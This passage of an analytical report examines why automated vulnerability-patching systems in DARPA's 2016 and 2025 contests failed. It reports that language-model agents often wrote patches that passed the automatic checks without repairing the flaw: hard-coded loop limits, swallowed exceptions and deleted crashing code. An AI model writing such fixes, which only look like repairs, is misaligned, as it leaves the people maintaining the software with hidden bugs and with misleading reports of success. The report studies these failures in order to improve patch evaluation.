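Unusual builds caused some of the misses. The challenges followed the conventions of OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software, and the teams had designed their systems around its standard configuration. One challenge based on libavif, an image library, started its fuzzer in a nonstandard way. PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, came with its own copy of the Java fuzzer Jazzer, which replaced the copy that a competing system had installed. Either difference could break a system's setup before it had properly begun searching for flaws.

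A flaw in systemd, which manages services on Linux computers, caused a crash only when the program ran the same input a second time. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, so their test would have triggered the crash. Some systems ran an input only once, so they missed the crash and discarded a valid proof of the flaw.

Other flaws could be detected only with the right sanitiser. In the video decoder dav1d, a calculation could produce a number too large for the space reserved for it. The usual sanitiser detects memory errors but not this kind of overflow, so a system had to build the program with a different one. Several teams had included it, but only Buttercup handled the flaw correctly.

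Systems also had to decide whether two crashes came from the same flaw. The network tool shadowsocks-libev had five flaws in one long function, and their crash reports differed only in the line number. Systems that grouped crashes by function treated all five as one flaw. Several flaws in PDFBox also produced almost identical crash reports, because they all made the program run until it exceeded the time limit. One of them was so easy to trigger that the fuzzer kept hitting it and never reached other flaws deeper in the code.

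Time limits could also cause a sound repair technique to fail. Atlantis allowed 30 minutes to patch each flaw because it might have to manage dozens of challenges. For one Wireshark flaw, building the software used up most of that time, and Atlantis failed to produce a valid patch. One of its patching agents later repaired the same flaw in the laboratory.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that applied only standard techniques, but applied them reliably, would have finished in the top three. The estimate somewhat favors the standard techniques, because in the laboratory the researchers ran the fuzzer only on harnesses they knew could reach a flaw and gave the patching agent a working proof to start from. A competing system had to divide its effort among as many as 55 harnesses in one project and find the proofs itself. Still, many of the obstacles were routine engineering problems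 that a team could have solved beforehand if it had anticipated them.

### Team Atlanta's near miss

Atlantis nearly entered the final with a fault that could have prevented it from patching anything. Team Atlanta explains that the rules did not allow patches to change a harness, so Atlantis skipped any file with the letters "fuzz" anywhere in its path. This way of identifying harness files had worked in every earlier challenge and in the team's own tests, where the files sat in folders such as "fuzz/" or had names such as "http_request_fuzzer.cc".

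After submitting its final version, the team ran one last integration test and discovered that the organisers had added "ossfuzz" to the names of projects taken from OSS-Fuzz, as in "r3-ossfuzz-sqlite3". Because "ossfuzz" contains "fuzz", Atlantis could have mistaken every file in such a project for part of a harness. It would then have kept finding flaws but not repaired them.

In the podcast DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), team leader Taesoo Kim recalls finding a serious one-line fault six hours before the deadline and having to wake up the people responsible for patching, at 5 am. He doesn't say what the line did, but the details match. The team fixed the fault in time.

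It later found that no project in the final had a name of this kind, so the original line would have done no harm. If the names had been different and the fault had gone unnoticed, Atlantis could have lost much of its score, because patches and bundles, nearly all of which included a patch, brought it 307 of its 393 points.

### Did independent designs protect Atlantis?

*PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on Atlantis's patching agents, points out that any failure in such a system can stop all of it. Team Atlanta's main defence against this was *N-version programming*, which means building several versions of a program independently so that one mistake is unlikely to disable them all.

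Atlantis therefore had three separate systems for finding flaws. Atlantis-C and Atlantis-Java each specialised in one language, while Atlantis-Multilang handled both. Atlantis-C inserted a lot of its own monitoring code when it built a program, which can make fuzzing more effective but can also break the build. Atlantis-Multilang inserted none and relied more heavily on language models, so it might still work if an unusual build made Atlantis-C fail.

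The team also split the language-model budget, giving 37 percent to Atlantis-Multilang, 19 percent each to Atlantis-C and Atlantis-Java, and 25 percent to the patching module. Each module also had a per-minute limit on how much text it could exchange with certain models. A module stuck in a loop could therefore use up only its own share.

Atlantis worked in every phase, but this is only weak evidence that building a system from several independent ones makes it more reliable. FuzzingBrain, Artiphishell and BugBuster also lasted until the end without this design, and FuzzingBrain's architecture was deliberately simple. Team Atlanta writes that when one approach failed, the others continued, but gives no example from the final. The team was also large and spent more than any other finalist, so Atlantis's reliability may owe as much to money and engineering effort as to redundancy.

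The protection did not prevent Atlantis from failing on POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files. The two POI challenges contained seven planted flaws, a ninth of the total. During both, Atlantis sent only heartbeat signals, the routine messages that show a system is still running. Atlantis-Java and Atlantis-Multilang should both have been searching the code. Something they shared probably failed first, such as the component that prepared each challenge and assigned machines to it, though they could have failed separately. Zhang and colleagues do not identify the cause.

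The "fuzz" rule carried the same risk. Having varied patching agents would not have helped Atlantis if a shared rule discarded the work before any of them received it. Independent designs protect against faults in one version of a component, but not against a mistake in a step that all the versions depend on.

### Language models or ordinary software?

No published account attributes a system-wide failure in the final to something a language model wrote or decided during the contest. Lacrosse ran out of memory, and BugBuster had a bug in its submission code. Buttercup and RoboDuck ran out of disk space or memory, if Zhang and colleagues are right about Wireshark. Artiphishell's wrong setting did concern language models, but it was a configuration error, not a bad answer from a model.

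The language models made every system dependent on outside services. During the practice rounds, Team Atlanta exhausted its quotas, hit limits on request length and encountered unexplained downtime. It prepared for the final by sending requests through software that could switch between providers. BugBuster also reached its limits on model use in a practice round. Zhang and colleagues don't attribute any failure in the final to a model service, although they could have missed one because the logs were incomplete.

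Model mistakes mostly affected individual tasks. Huang and colleagues report that models often wrote patches that stopped the crash but failed the functional tests. Models also had trouble with the line numbers that the patch format required, and they hallucinated more in long conversations. The patching loop could catch many of these errors and try again, but a system could not recover this way when its scheduler crashed.

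FuzzingBrain's fault is harder to classify. Several of its strategies searched for a proof at the same time and saved their results in the same folder under the same filename. After one strategy found a working proof and reported success, another could overwrite the file with a failed attempt before the system submitted it. FuzzingBrain would then submit the failed attempt as a proof.

Huang and colleagues found this race condition in the second practice round. In the final, seven of FuzzingBrain's 35 counted proofs were wrong, but there is no evidence that the same fault caused these errors. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the system's invalid submissions to bursts of submissions on a few challenges.

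A language model may have introduced the race condition months before the final, while helping to build FuzzingBrain. AI wrote most of the system's code, and Huang and colleagues don't say who or what wrote the faulty lines. Human programmers also wrote many race conditions long before language models existed.

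## How often did the 2016 patches break the programs they were meant to protect?

A system that kept running could still damage programs with its patches. Mechanical Phish, the best documented of the 2016 finalists, patched 78 of the final's 82 programs and then withdrew 17 of the patches (22 percent), ten because they had broken the program and seven because they had made it too slow. Its builders had expected less than 2 percent of patches to have these problems.

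### How a machine patches a compiled program

After repairing source code, a programmer uses a compiler to rebuild the program. The compiler assigns a memory address to each instruction and piece of data, and writes those addresses into the program as ordinary numbers. *Ramblr* (Wang, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017) explains that the compiler then discards its record of which numbers are addresses. If a tool later inserts code in the middle of the compiled program, everything after that point moves, and any address that refers to the moved parts is wrong.

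One way to avoid this is a *detour*, which leaves the original code where it is. The tool overwrites an instruction with a jump to a new area of the program, where the processor runs the overwritten instruction and the added code before jumping back. Detours rarely break a program, but they make it larger, and the jumps slow it down. When a stretch of code was too short to hold the jump, Mechanical Phish had to leave out the patch and any other patch that depended on it.

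The other method is *reassembly*. The tool turns the whole program back into a readable list of instructions, replaces every address with a label, inserts the new code and builds the program again. The result runs as fast as the original, apart from the time the added code takes. But the tool has to work out which numbers are addresses, and it can mistake an ordinary number for an address or miss a real one.

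Wang and colleagues give an example of each mistake. In the first, a program contains the decimal number 4 × 10⁻³⁴, which a computer stores as the same four bytes as the whole number 134,540,349. If that number is also an address in the program's code, a careless tool will treat the decimal as an address and change it. In the second, a program counts how often a user picks option A or option B. The letter A has the code 65 and each counter takes up four bytes, so the compiler saves time by subtracting 65 × 4 = 260 from the address of the counters in advance. The result no longer points to any part of the program, so a tool that checks only its value will leave it unchanged. Once reassembly has moved the counters, the program will write to the wrong place.

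Reassembly was a new technique in 2016. When Wang and colleagues tested an earlier tool, Uroboros, on programs from the contest, it failed on about a quarter of those compiled with stronger optimisation, in which the compiler rearranges code to make it faster. Their own tool, Ramblr, succeeded on more than 98 percent at every level of optimisation, and on all 141 programs compiled without any. Mechanical Phish used Ramblr as its main method and detours as the fallback.

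Trail of Bits translated the whole program into a modern compiler's internal notation, changed it there and translated it back. Xandra had its own rewriter, Zipr. According to *Zipr*, the paper on that tool, the leading rewriters kept a copy of the original code inside the patched program and so at least doubled its size. Contest rules let a program grow by only 20 percent before it lost points.

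Recovering source code from a compiled program and recompiling it would make patching much easier, but this seldom works on a whole program. *Automatically Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Binary Programs via Partially Recompilable Decompilation*, which used programs from the same contest, reports success with up to 79 percent of individual functions but only 1.7 percent of complete C programs.

### General hardening and fixes for one flaw

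A system also had to choose between general hardening and a check at one known flaw, the two kinds of patch that Mayhem used. Hardening can stop attacks through flaws the system never found, but it changes far more of the program, so it is more likely to slow the program down or break it.

Mechanical Phish's main protection shows how this can happen. When a program calls a function, it stores the address it should return to afterwards, and many attacks overwrite that address. Mechanical Phish added code that scrambled the stored address with a random number at the start of each function and unscrambled it at the end. An attacker who overwrote the address would send the program to a meaningless location, where it would normally crash without giving the attacker control.

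However, a function can end in several places. If the tool missed one of them, the program would try to return to an address that was still scrambled and fail during normal use. Mechanical Phish therefore skipped functions whose beginning or end it could not identify with confidence. It also skipped any function that more than five others called, since these were probably standard utilities and protecting them would have slowed the program too much. Skipping these functions made the patched program safer to run but slightly easier to attack.

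Shellphish had used a riskier kind of hardening in the 2015 qualifier. Their tool Fidget inserted thousands of unused bytes between a function's variables, so that data overflowing from one variable would not reach the next. But a compiled program doesn't clearly mark where each variable ends. When Fidget put its padding in the middle of a list, the result was, in the team's words, "hilariously broken". They dropped the tool just before the final because they found a fundamental bug and had no time to fix it.

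A fix for one flaw changes less code than hardening does, but the system has to find the flaw first. Shellphish planned such fixes for the final but never finished them, because the team was short of people and worried about the penalty for replacing the same program too many times. Trail of Bits tried both approaches for the qualifier and chose hardening alone. Its single-flaw patches were slightly faster, but hardening also covered bugs that its system had not found.

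### The forecast of under 2 percent

Shellphish tested their patches on every contest program that DARPA had released, compiling each with seven optimisation settings to get more cases. For each patched program, they picked ten recorded exchanges between a user and the program at random, checked whether it still responded correctly, and measured how much the patch had slowed it down. Fewer than 2 percent of the patched programs were broken or fell below 85 percent on performance, the level at which Mechanical Phish was to withdraw a patch.

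The team concluded that in-depth testing during the final was unnecessary, and their unreliable speed measurements also made such tests less useful. Mechanical Phish would instead give each patched program a few fixed inputs, such as the letter B or several blank lines, and check that it did not crash. A patched program that returned a wrong answer to every real request could pass this check.

Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) recall in *Mechanical Phish* that the apparent quality of the patches also encouraged the team, a few hours before the start, to have the system patch every program it could. The forecast had therefore led the team to remove a safeguard and to increase the number of programs that might need it.

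For each challenge, Mechanical Phish tried to make three patched versions. The first used detours, the second used reassembly, and the third used reassembly plus optimisations to offset the slowdown from the protections. The team ranked the detour version as the most reliable but slowest, and the optimised version as the fastest but least reliable. Mechanical Phish submitted the fastest version that passed the crash check, which was also the one most likely to be broken. If that version failed in play, the system restored the original, flawed program instead of trying the more reliable detour version, and never patched that program again.

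At the 2 percent failure rate that Shellphish had expected, one or two of the 78 patches would have failed. Seventeen failed, which is far too many to be bad luck. Some of the seven programs recorded as slow may have been false alarms, because the organisers' measurements sometimes interfered with each other. But the ten broken programs alone account for 13 percent of the 78 patches, more than six times the rate expected for both problems together.

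### Why the tests did not predict the final

Shellphish report that the patches did worse on the programs used in the final but do not explain why. Publications by the team and its colleagues suggest several possible reasons.

The 725 compiled programs in Wang and colleagues' version of the test set were less varied than that number suggests, because they came from only 143 originals. Compiling one program six ways shows whether a tool can handle different compiler settings, but it reveals little about how the tool would handle programs that somebody else wrote in a different style. The builders had also developed their tools on these programs, so they had already had the chance to fix any failures. They had no such chance with any of the final's 82 programs.

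Wang and colleagues also left out every challenge made up of several programs working together, because they could not have told from a failed test which program was at fault. The final included such challenges. If Shellphish's own tests also left them out, the forecast did not cover them.

Testing each program with ten exchanges would also miss many partial failures. A patch that broke one exchange in fifty would pass ten random exchanges about 82 percent of the time. In the final, the organisers ran a program called a poller. Forensic Focus' *CGC Monitor*, a talk by a member of the contest's infrastructure team, describes the poller as exercising every function a service was expected to have. GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge* adds that each challenge's author had to supply a generator that could produce millions of sample exchanges.

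The code that Mechanical Phish added to programs may have caused more trouble than reassembly itself. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues write that nearly all of the qualifier's programs were compiled without optimisation, and Shellphish found the same of most samples for the final. Ramblr had correctly reassembled every unoptimised program in its tests. If the final's programs were similar, the likelier causes are Mechanical Phish's protections, its optimisations and the code it added to confuse rivals' analysis tools. Shellphish's earlier tests should have caught such problems, but the team built the reassembler only several weeks before the final and had little time to test everything together.

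One speed improvement was especially risky. DARPA's compiler put the same PDF document into every program, along with code that read all of it each time the program started. Mechanical Phish removed the PDF to save time. But some programs also used data from the PDF for other purposes, apparently as a deliberate test of the patching tools. Removing the PDF without checking for such uses would break those programs. The team does not connect any of its ten broken programs to the PDF.

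Wang and colleagues presented Ramblr as a tool that would either provide some guarantee that a rebuilt program would work or reject the program. It rejected one program that stored its addresses in encrypted form. A year later, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, who included several of the same people, more cautiously called the method "best-effort" and wrote that it did not guarantee that the tool would never mistake a number for an address. They doubted that it would work well on large commercial programs.

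### Mayhem's regression tests

Mayhem generated regression tests for each program and used them to compare several patched versions with the original. In *DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, Musca lists two ways Mayhem made these patches, hot patching and recompilation, which roughly correspond to Mechanical Phish's detours and reassembly.

This approach has the advantage of testing the particular program, so Mayhem could reject a patch because of what it did to that program. Even if Shellphish's forecast had been right, Mechanical Phish could not have used it to identify which one or two patches would fail.

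Regression tests can also miss damage in parts of a program they don't run, and a patched program can fail a test even when nothing is wrong with it. GrammaTech describes a program that gave each user a random code to log in with. Replaying a recorded session would send the old code and produce an error, so a system that relied on such a recording would reject a good patch unless it recognised the code and replaced it with the new one.

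Brumley later set a stricter standard for software outside the contest. In ForAllSecure's *Open Source Security Podcast EP. 151*, he recalls companies that wanted to use the contest technology but tested their software by putting it on a vehicle and flying it. He told them the technology was not right for them, because a program needed proper regression tests "before we even touch it".

Mayhem had the best availability of the seven finalists, but this is weak evidence that its tests worked. Mayhem patched only ten programs, by Shellphish's count, and was inactive for much of the second half, so it had few chances to break anything.

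### The other finalists

*A League of Extraordinary Machines* (Davidson, 2017) ranks the finalists by availability. Mayhem came first, followed by Xandra, Jima, Rubeus, Mechanical Phish, Galactica and Crspy. The ranking does not show how many programs each system broke, because availability fell to zero whenever a system replaced a program, even with a perfect patch. Mechanical Phish and Galactica, which came fifth and sixth, made the most replacements, with 107 and 108. The charts on MIT Lincoln Laboratory's archive page show total scores, the share of possible points earned in each round and the share of challenges deployed, so they do not separate availability lost to broken programs from availability lost to replacement either.

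Xandra's result is the most interesting because it combined good protection with high availability. Nguyen-Tuong, Davidson and Hiser (2018) report in *Xandra* that the system came first for security and second for availability. It used both general hardening and fixes for particular flaws. One protection placed a marker after each function call and checked for it before the function returned, which made it harder for an attacker to redirect the program. To save time, Xandra omitted the check wherever it could prove the code was safe. It could also withdraw a patch that performed badly.

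According to Davidson, a rival got past Xandra's defences in only one program, for one round. Yet Shellphish's figures show rivals exploiting Xandra's programs 61 times, counting each program once per round. Most of those attacks must therefore have hit programs that Xandra had not patched at the time. Xandra's high availability may be due as much to leaving programs unpatched as to the quality of its patches.

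### Clean exits in the 2015 qualifier

In the qualifier, a second team, Trail of Bits, successfully patched 94 programs. Of these, 56 kept all their functions, 30 kept some and eight did not work at all, so about two in five patches did at least some damage. The company still ranked fifth among the top ten teams for the number of patched programs that worked fully. It suspected that its translation tool had caused the damage.

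The "fatal flaw" that kept the company out of the final was that its patched programs ran too slowly. By the official measurements, they typically needed 76 percent more processor time than the originals, the worst result among the top ten. The company had measured an increase of no more than 33 percent, so it had worked on reducing memory use instead.

Some of the breakage was deliberate. In the qualifier, an input that crashed a program counted as a successful attack, and a patch earned defence points if it prevented the crash. A program that exited normally had not crashed. Shellphish examined the published patches and found that at least one of the teams that qualified had exploited this. Whenever that team's system found a crash, it replaced the instruction responsible with a call to exit.

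This fixed the flaw by removing the part of the program that contained it. The program would quit whenever a user's valid request reached that instruction. The team lost points for damaged functions but still earned what Shellphish call a "non-negligible" score. People had read the rules and programmed the system to patch this way, and they could have predicted both the points and the damage.

Shellphish and Trail of Bits used a milder version, in which the program exited only if an instruction was about to access memory it wasn't allowed to. Shellphish's tool, CGrex, ran the program on an input known to crash it, found the instruction responsible and the memory address it would use, and inserted a check just before it. DECREE had no system call for checking whether an address was valid, so CGrex passed the address to other calls, such as the one that supplied random numbers, and looked at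 the error they returned. It repeated this until none of the known inputs caused a crash.

This check did much less harm, because the program exited only when it would otherwise have crashed. But an attacker could still shut the program down by sending the same input. In the final, exiting cleanly instead of crashing no longer helped, because a proof had to be an exploit. Several of Mechanical Phish's protections in 2016 instead let the program crash before an attacker could take it over.

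## Did the 2025 patches repair the software or only stop the crash?

After the contest, Team Atlanta reviewed the patches from its winning system, Atlantis, by hand. It judged 27 of the 28 patches for planted flaws to be correct repairs, but only four of the 14 for flaws nobody had planted. Neither *PatchIsland*, which reports this review, nor Zhang and colleagues give similar figures for the other six systems. In laboratory tests, language models have often written patches that passed every automatic check but were still wrong.

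### How a wrong patch passes the checks

Every system's patching loop required the patched software to build and to no longer crash on the proof of vulnerability. All except BugBuster's also required the project's own tests to pass. In Atlantis, Buttercup, RoboDuck and Artiphishell, one component looked for the cause before another wrote the patch.

Diagnosis usually starts from the sanitiser's crash report, which lists the functions that were running when the program failed, but the mistake may be elsewhere in the code. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language. Its compiler prepares a Ruby program, and its virtual machine runs it. The compiler should pack the arguments of a function call into an array once there are 15 of them, but because of a wrong number in one condition, it sometimes left them unpacked. The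 virtual machine then treated an ordinary value as the address of an array and read memory it should not have read.

mruby's developers corrected the condition in the compiler. A coding agent instead made the virtual machine check, at the point of the crash, that the value was an array. The reported crash stopped, but the same mistake could still crash the program through other functions. And if the first argument happened to be an array, the program would take it for the whole list of arguments and compute a wrong answer without any error.

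Agents often patch near the crash. Shen and colleagues ran OpenAI's Codex agent on 300 older flaws. For 92 of them, the proper fix was outside the functions listed in the crash report. In 64 percent of those 92 cases, Codex changed one of the listed functions instead and stopped the crash.

A project's tests catch some of these patches, but only if a test covers the behaviour that changed. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) gives an example from PHP, whose range function lists the values between two endpoints. The call range(9.9, []), with an empty array as one endpoint, crashed PHP because the function wrongly treated the endpoints as text.

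PHP's developers corrected the condition that decides whether the endpoints passed to range() are text. A more cautious patch could report an error whenever either endpoint isn't text. Both patches stop the crash and pass all the tests PHP had at the time. But the cautious patch rejects range(9.9, '0'), which PHP should accept by converting the text to a number. The only test that distinguishes the two patches is one the developers added with their fix.

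A patching loop can make the problem worse, because it stops at the first patch that passes. Le and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.0 on 62 bugs in programs written in Go and found that extra information made it much better at stopping the crash but only slightly better at repairing the program as its developers intended. Given only a description of the bug, the model stopped the crash in 69 percent of cases and passed the developers' later tests in 42 percent. When it also received a short, readable program that triggered the bug, the figures rose to 95 and 48 percent.

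### What reviewers found wrong

Zhang and colleagues tested two patching agents on the final's 63 planted flaws, under easier conditions than the contest's. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a simple agent from Atlantis with no separate diagnosis step. Both agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, and received a working proof and a crash report for every flaw. Each agent ran three times per flaw. Two reviewers then independently judged the patches that built successfully and passed the crash and functional tests.

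Claude Code produced passing patches for 53 flaws, but for 20 of these (38 percent) none of its patches was correct. For MultiRetrieval the figure was 26 of 57 (46 percent). These must be shares of flaws, not shares of patches as Zhang and colleagues present them, because the remaining 33 and 31 match the number of flaws each agent repaired. An agent was therefore counted as having repaired a flaw even if it did so in only one of its three runs. Generating all the patches cost about $341 in model use, and reviewing them took two person-weeks.

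Some of the wrong patches treated only a symptom. Three flaws in PDFBox and one in POI made the program run until it exceeded its time limit. A common patch added a hard-coded limit on how many times a loop could repeat, so the program finished in time and passed the test. But whatever should have ended the loop was still broken, and the fixed limit could also stop the program before it finished processing a large, harmless document.

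Other patches changed what the program did. The image library libavif had a flaw that made it read past the end of a block of memory. One patch stopped this but gave the edges of images the wrong colours. libavif stores colour separately from brightness and uses neighbouring pixels to convert both into the red, green and blue that a screen displays, but the patch handled those neighbouring pixels wrongly. The patched library would still pass a test that checked only whether an image opened.

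In Commons Compress, a Java library for archives, a malicious archive could use a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) to reach outside the folder meant for its contents. A correct patch would check where the link led without changing the link. One of the wrong patches rewrote relative links, which give a location starting from the current folder, as full paths from the root of the disk. If a user later moved the unpacked folder, its links would still point to the old location.

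Some patches introduced new bugs. One patch to shadowsocks-libev contained an extra "break", an instruction that makes a C program leave the current loop or group of cases early, so the program could never reach part of the encoding code. In systemd, which released the same piece of memory twice, a patch deleted an instruction that released memory. This caused a leak, where the program keeps memory it no longer needs.

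The agents also left repairs unfinished. Mongoose, a networking library, combines its source files into one large file for compilation. The agents patched the original files, which the crash reports named, but missed the combined copy. They also lacked knowledge needed to repair Wireshark. Several patches confused the length that a network packet states, which an attacker can falsify, with the length that Wireshark has verified.

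### Atlantis's patches in the final

*PatchIsland* provides the best evidence on patches from the contest itself. Atlantis submitted 42 patches, 28 for planted flaws and 14 for unplanned ones. Team Atlanta judged that one of the patches for planted flaws was wrong, as were ten of those for unplanned flaws. The unplanned flaws were either zero-days or mistakes that the organisers had made while planting other flaws.

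Atlantis's success with planted flaws looks far better than Claude Code's in the laboratory, but Atlantis patched only flaws for which it had found a proof. Claude Code also had to attempt the flaws that no system found, including several of the PDFBox flaws that no patching agent fixed.

*PatchIsland* attributes the poor result for unplanned flaws to a lack of functional tests. The organisers had prepared tests with the planted flaws in mind, but could not do this for flaws they did not know about. Nobody can do it for zero-days in ordinary software either, so the result of four correct patches out of 14 may be a better guide to real use than the 27 out of 28. However, 14 patches are too few for a reliable rate, and Team Atlanta judged its own work.

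One of the wrong patches was for a Java program that passed incoming data to a library for reading JSON, a common text format. Certain data made the library read beyond the end of an array. Atlantis wrapped the call to the library in code that caught this one type of error and returned an empty value. The program stopped crashing, but the fault in the library remained, and any code that expected data would receive nothing.

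A cruder version of this trick is a catch-all handler, which wraps a program's entry point and suppresses every type of error. Team Atlanta gives it as an example of a false fix and writes that its agents carefully avoided such fixes, but the JSON patch shows that they did not always succeed.

Team Atlanta had noticed the danger during development. Some of its agents quickly produced patches that removed a function or made it return early, and these often passed when a project had few tests. Since Atlantis stopped at the first passing patch, it would often have chosen one from a fast but error-prone agent. The team therefore first ran the agents that were more likely to be right. Its paper *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* lists plausible but incorrect patches among the biggest risks. The designers had predicted this type of failure, but neither they nor Atlantis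 could tell which patches would be incorrect.

Atlantis could also repair flaws beyond the one that caused the crash. The parser in shadowsocks-libev checked how many characters remained before reading the rest of the word "true", "false" or "null", and each of the three checks was one character short. Atlantis had a proof only for "true", but its patch corrected all three checks, repairing three planted flaws.

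### What the accuracy rates measure

The official results include an accuracy rate for each team's patches. The table lists these rates, as reported by Zhang and colleagues, along with the crash inputs each system reran before submitting a patch and any checks it ran beyond the basic ones.

| System | Counted patches | Accurate | Rate | Crash inputs rerun | Further checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
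| Artiphishell | 11 | 11 | 100% | up to 20 per flaw | model review, 5 minutes of fuzzing |
| Atlantis | 37 | 31 | 83.8% | all | model review |
| Buttercup | 24 | 19 | 79.2% | up to 15 per sanitiser | none |
| BugBuster | 4 | 3 | 75.0% | all | none |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 1 | 33.3% | one | none |
| RoboDuck | 63 | 20 | 31.7% | all | none |
| FuzzingBrain | 60 | 14 | 23.3% | up to 5 | model review and 25 seconds of fuzzing, only for patches without a proof |

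The organisers looked for the smallest set of patches that fixed all the flaws a team had repaired, and preferred narrow patches to broad ones. They counted every patch outside that set as inaccurate, even if it was a perfect repair. A low accuracy rate therefore does not mean that most of a team's patches damaged the software.

The rate also leaves out patches that failed the functional tests. These counted as neutral, although they are the most likely to have broken something. Atlantis, for example, submitted 42 patches, but only 37 counted toward its rate. The other five were probably neutral, and including them would lower the rate from 84 to 74 percent.

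It is also unclear whether the organisers would have noticed a patch that changed the program in a way no test covered. *PatchIsland* reports that the organisers reviewed every patch by hand after the contest, but Zhang and colleagues, some of whom helped organise it, describe only automatic tests. If those tests were the only check, a patch that gave images the wrong colours could have counted as accurate. Zhang and colleagues still use these rates to argue that most contest systems produced semantically incorrect patches less often than Claude Code and MultiRetrieval did in the laboratory. The comparison is weak because the laboratory figures come from a manual review and the contest rates depend heavily on duplicates.

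Duplicates probably explain much of the gap between the teams. Before submitting, the four systems with the highest rates calculated a small set of patches that covered all their known crashes, which the other three did not do. RoboDuck's and FuzzingBrain's invalid patches came in bursts, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that both systems generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates.

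The three systems with the lowest rates were also the only ones that submitted patches for flaws they had never triggered. They had no crash to rerun, so they could not do even the basic test on these patches. Some of the patches may still have been right. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 11 patches for zero-days in Java, three of which had no proof.

Artiphishell's perfect rate is based on 11 patches. A system whose patches were right four times out of five would still get 11 in a row about 9 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rate both to Artiphishell's strict filtering and to the particular challenges it happened to patch. Strict filtering may also have reduced the number of flaws it repaired. *PatchIsland* reports that Artiphishell found 28 flaws and repaired 11, while Buttercup repaired more than half of the 34 it found.

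### Newer models

The laboratory error rates of 38 and 46 percent are now out of date. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeated the test on the same 63 flaws. The best agents of early 2026 repaired about 45, compared with 33 for Claude Code in 2025. About 20 percent of the flaws they seemed to have repaired had a wrong patch, roughly half the earlier rate. The team ran each agent only once. The newer models' training data might also have included some of the fixes, which the organisers released after the contest.

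Le and colleagues found similar progress on 112 real bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust projects. They ran each patch against the tests developers had added when fixing the bug. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the crash for 90 percent of the bugs but passed the developers' tests for only 61 percent. About one in three of its crash-stopping patches therefore failed, down from 44 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.0. Not every failure is a bad repair, because a patch can fail these tests by making a different but defensible choice.

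The hardest test is PatchBench, a set of 213 flaws in C and C++ projects. Shen and colleagues kept only flaws whose proper fix lay outside the functions in the crash report. They also moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code so that a model could not repeat a published fix. About a quarter of agents' patches closely matched the developers' own on the older set of flaws, but almost none did on PatchBench.

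The table shows the percentage of flaws for which each agent's patch passed. Buttercup and RoboDuck ran with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Atlantis ran with both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Agent | Stopped original crash | Stopped related crashes too | Kept correct behaviour | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 70.9 | 59.2 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 68.1 | 56.8 |
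| Atlantis | 92.0 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 48.4 |
| Buttercup | 72.3 | 58.2 | 64.8 | 42.7 |
| RoboDuck | 46.5 | 39.9 | 51.6 | 29.6 |

PatchBench leaves out flaws that an agent can fix where the crash occurs, so it overstates how often these agents fail on ordinary flaws. But it shows that even with better models, agents still stop some crashes without repairing the cause. When Shen and colleagues raised the spending limit from $5 to $25 per flaw, Codex's share rose only from 59.2 to 61.5 percent.

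Codex wrote 81 patches that stopped the original crash but failed another part of the evaluation. Of these, 41 added an incomplete check near the crash. A less common error was deleting the code that crashed. In nDPI, which analyses network traffic, Buttercup removed the whole block that extracted information about encrypted connections.

The contest systems did worse than general coding agents even when both used the same new models. Shen and colleagues blame designs that made up for the weaknesses of older models. One of Atlantis's agents, for example, could change only a single function per patch. Buttercup's search component failed to find the relevant code for 23.5 percent of the flaws, and RoboDuck sometimes ended a run early.

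### Which further checks would help?

Testing patches against more crash inputs catches those that block only one route to a flaw. Shen and colleagues fuzzed each flawed program for ten minutes with a tool that stayed close to the original crash, then for another ten with an ordinary fuzzer. The first method found a median of 33 new crash inputs per flaw, and the second found four. About one in six of the Codex patches that stopped the original crash failed on at least one new input. A contest system could test its patches only against the proofs it had found itself, while the organisers also used other teams' proofs.

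Fuzzing the program again after patching it can expose the same incomplete repairs, as well as new crashes caused by the patch. Artiphishell fuzzed for five minutes, which reduced the value of a patch by only about 0.04 points in a six-hour challenge. But a fuzzer normally checks for crashes and sanitiser errors, so it would not detect wrong colours or rewritten links. Averaged over all the agents in PatchBench, only about 4 percent of patches caused new sanitiser errors on harmless inputs, while about 25 percent failed a comparison of the program's output.

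For that comparison, Shen and colleagues ran the patched program and a correctly repaired version on the same harmless inputs. Eighteen of Codex's patches failed this check after passing all the others. The researchers read all 18 and found that none repaired the flaw properly. In practice, no correctly repaired version exists yet when a system writes its patch. The system could compare its patch with the flawed original, but it might then reject a correct patch that changes the output, as the proper fix for mruby did. About 7 percent of the patches that passed every check, from both Codex and Atlantis, still left part of the cause in place.

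A second language model could review a patch and notice mistakes that no test covers, but the contest does not show whether this works. Artiphishell had a model review all its patches, and FuzzingBrain had one review those without a proof, yet one of these systems had the highest accuracy rate and the other the lowest. Zhang and colleagues observe that the more accurate systems used several proofs, fuzzing after the patch or feedback from a model, but they did not test these measures separately. The reviewing model may also have the same gaps in knowledge as the model that wrote the patch, such as not knowing which of Wireshark's two packet lengths it can trust.

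## Which strategies paid off, and who had chosen them?

Before each final, people wrote the rules their systems would use to decide when to patch, when to attack and whether to submit work that might be wrong. In 2016, many of these rules lost points. fuzyll calculated from DARPA's score data that an entrant that submitted nothing would have earned 258,500 points and finished third, behind Mayhem and Xandra. In 2025, a penalty for wrong submissions moved RoboDuck from second place to third, which cost its team, Theori, $1.5 million in prize money.

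### When a 2016 patch was worth its cost

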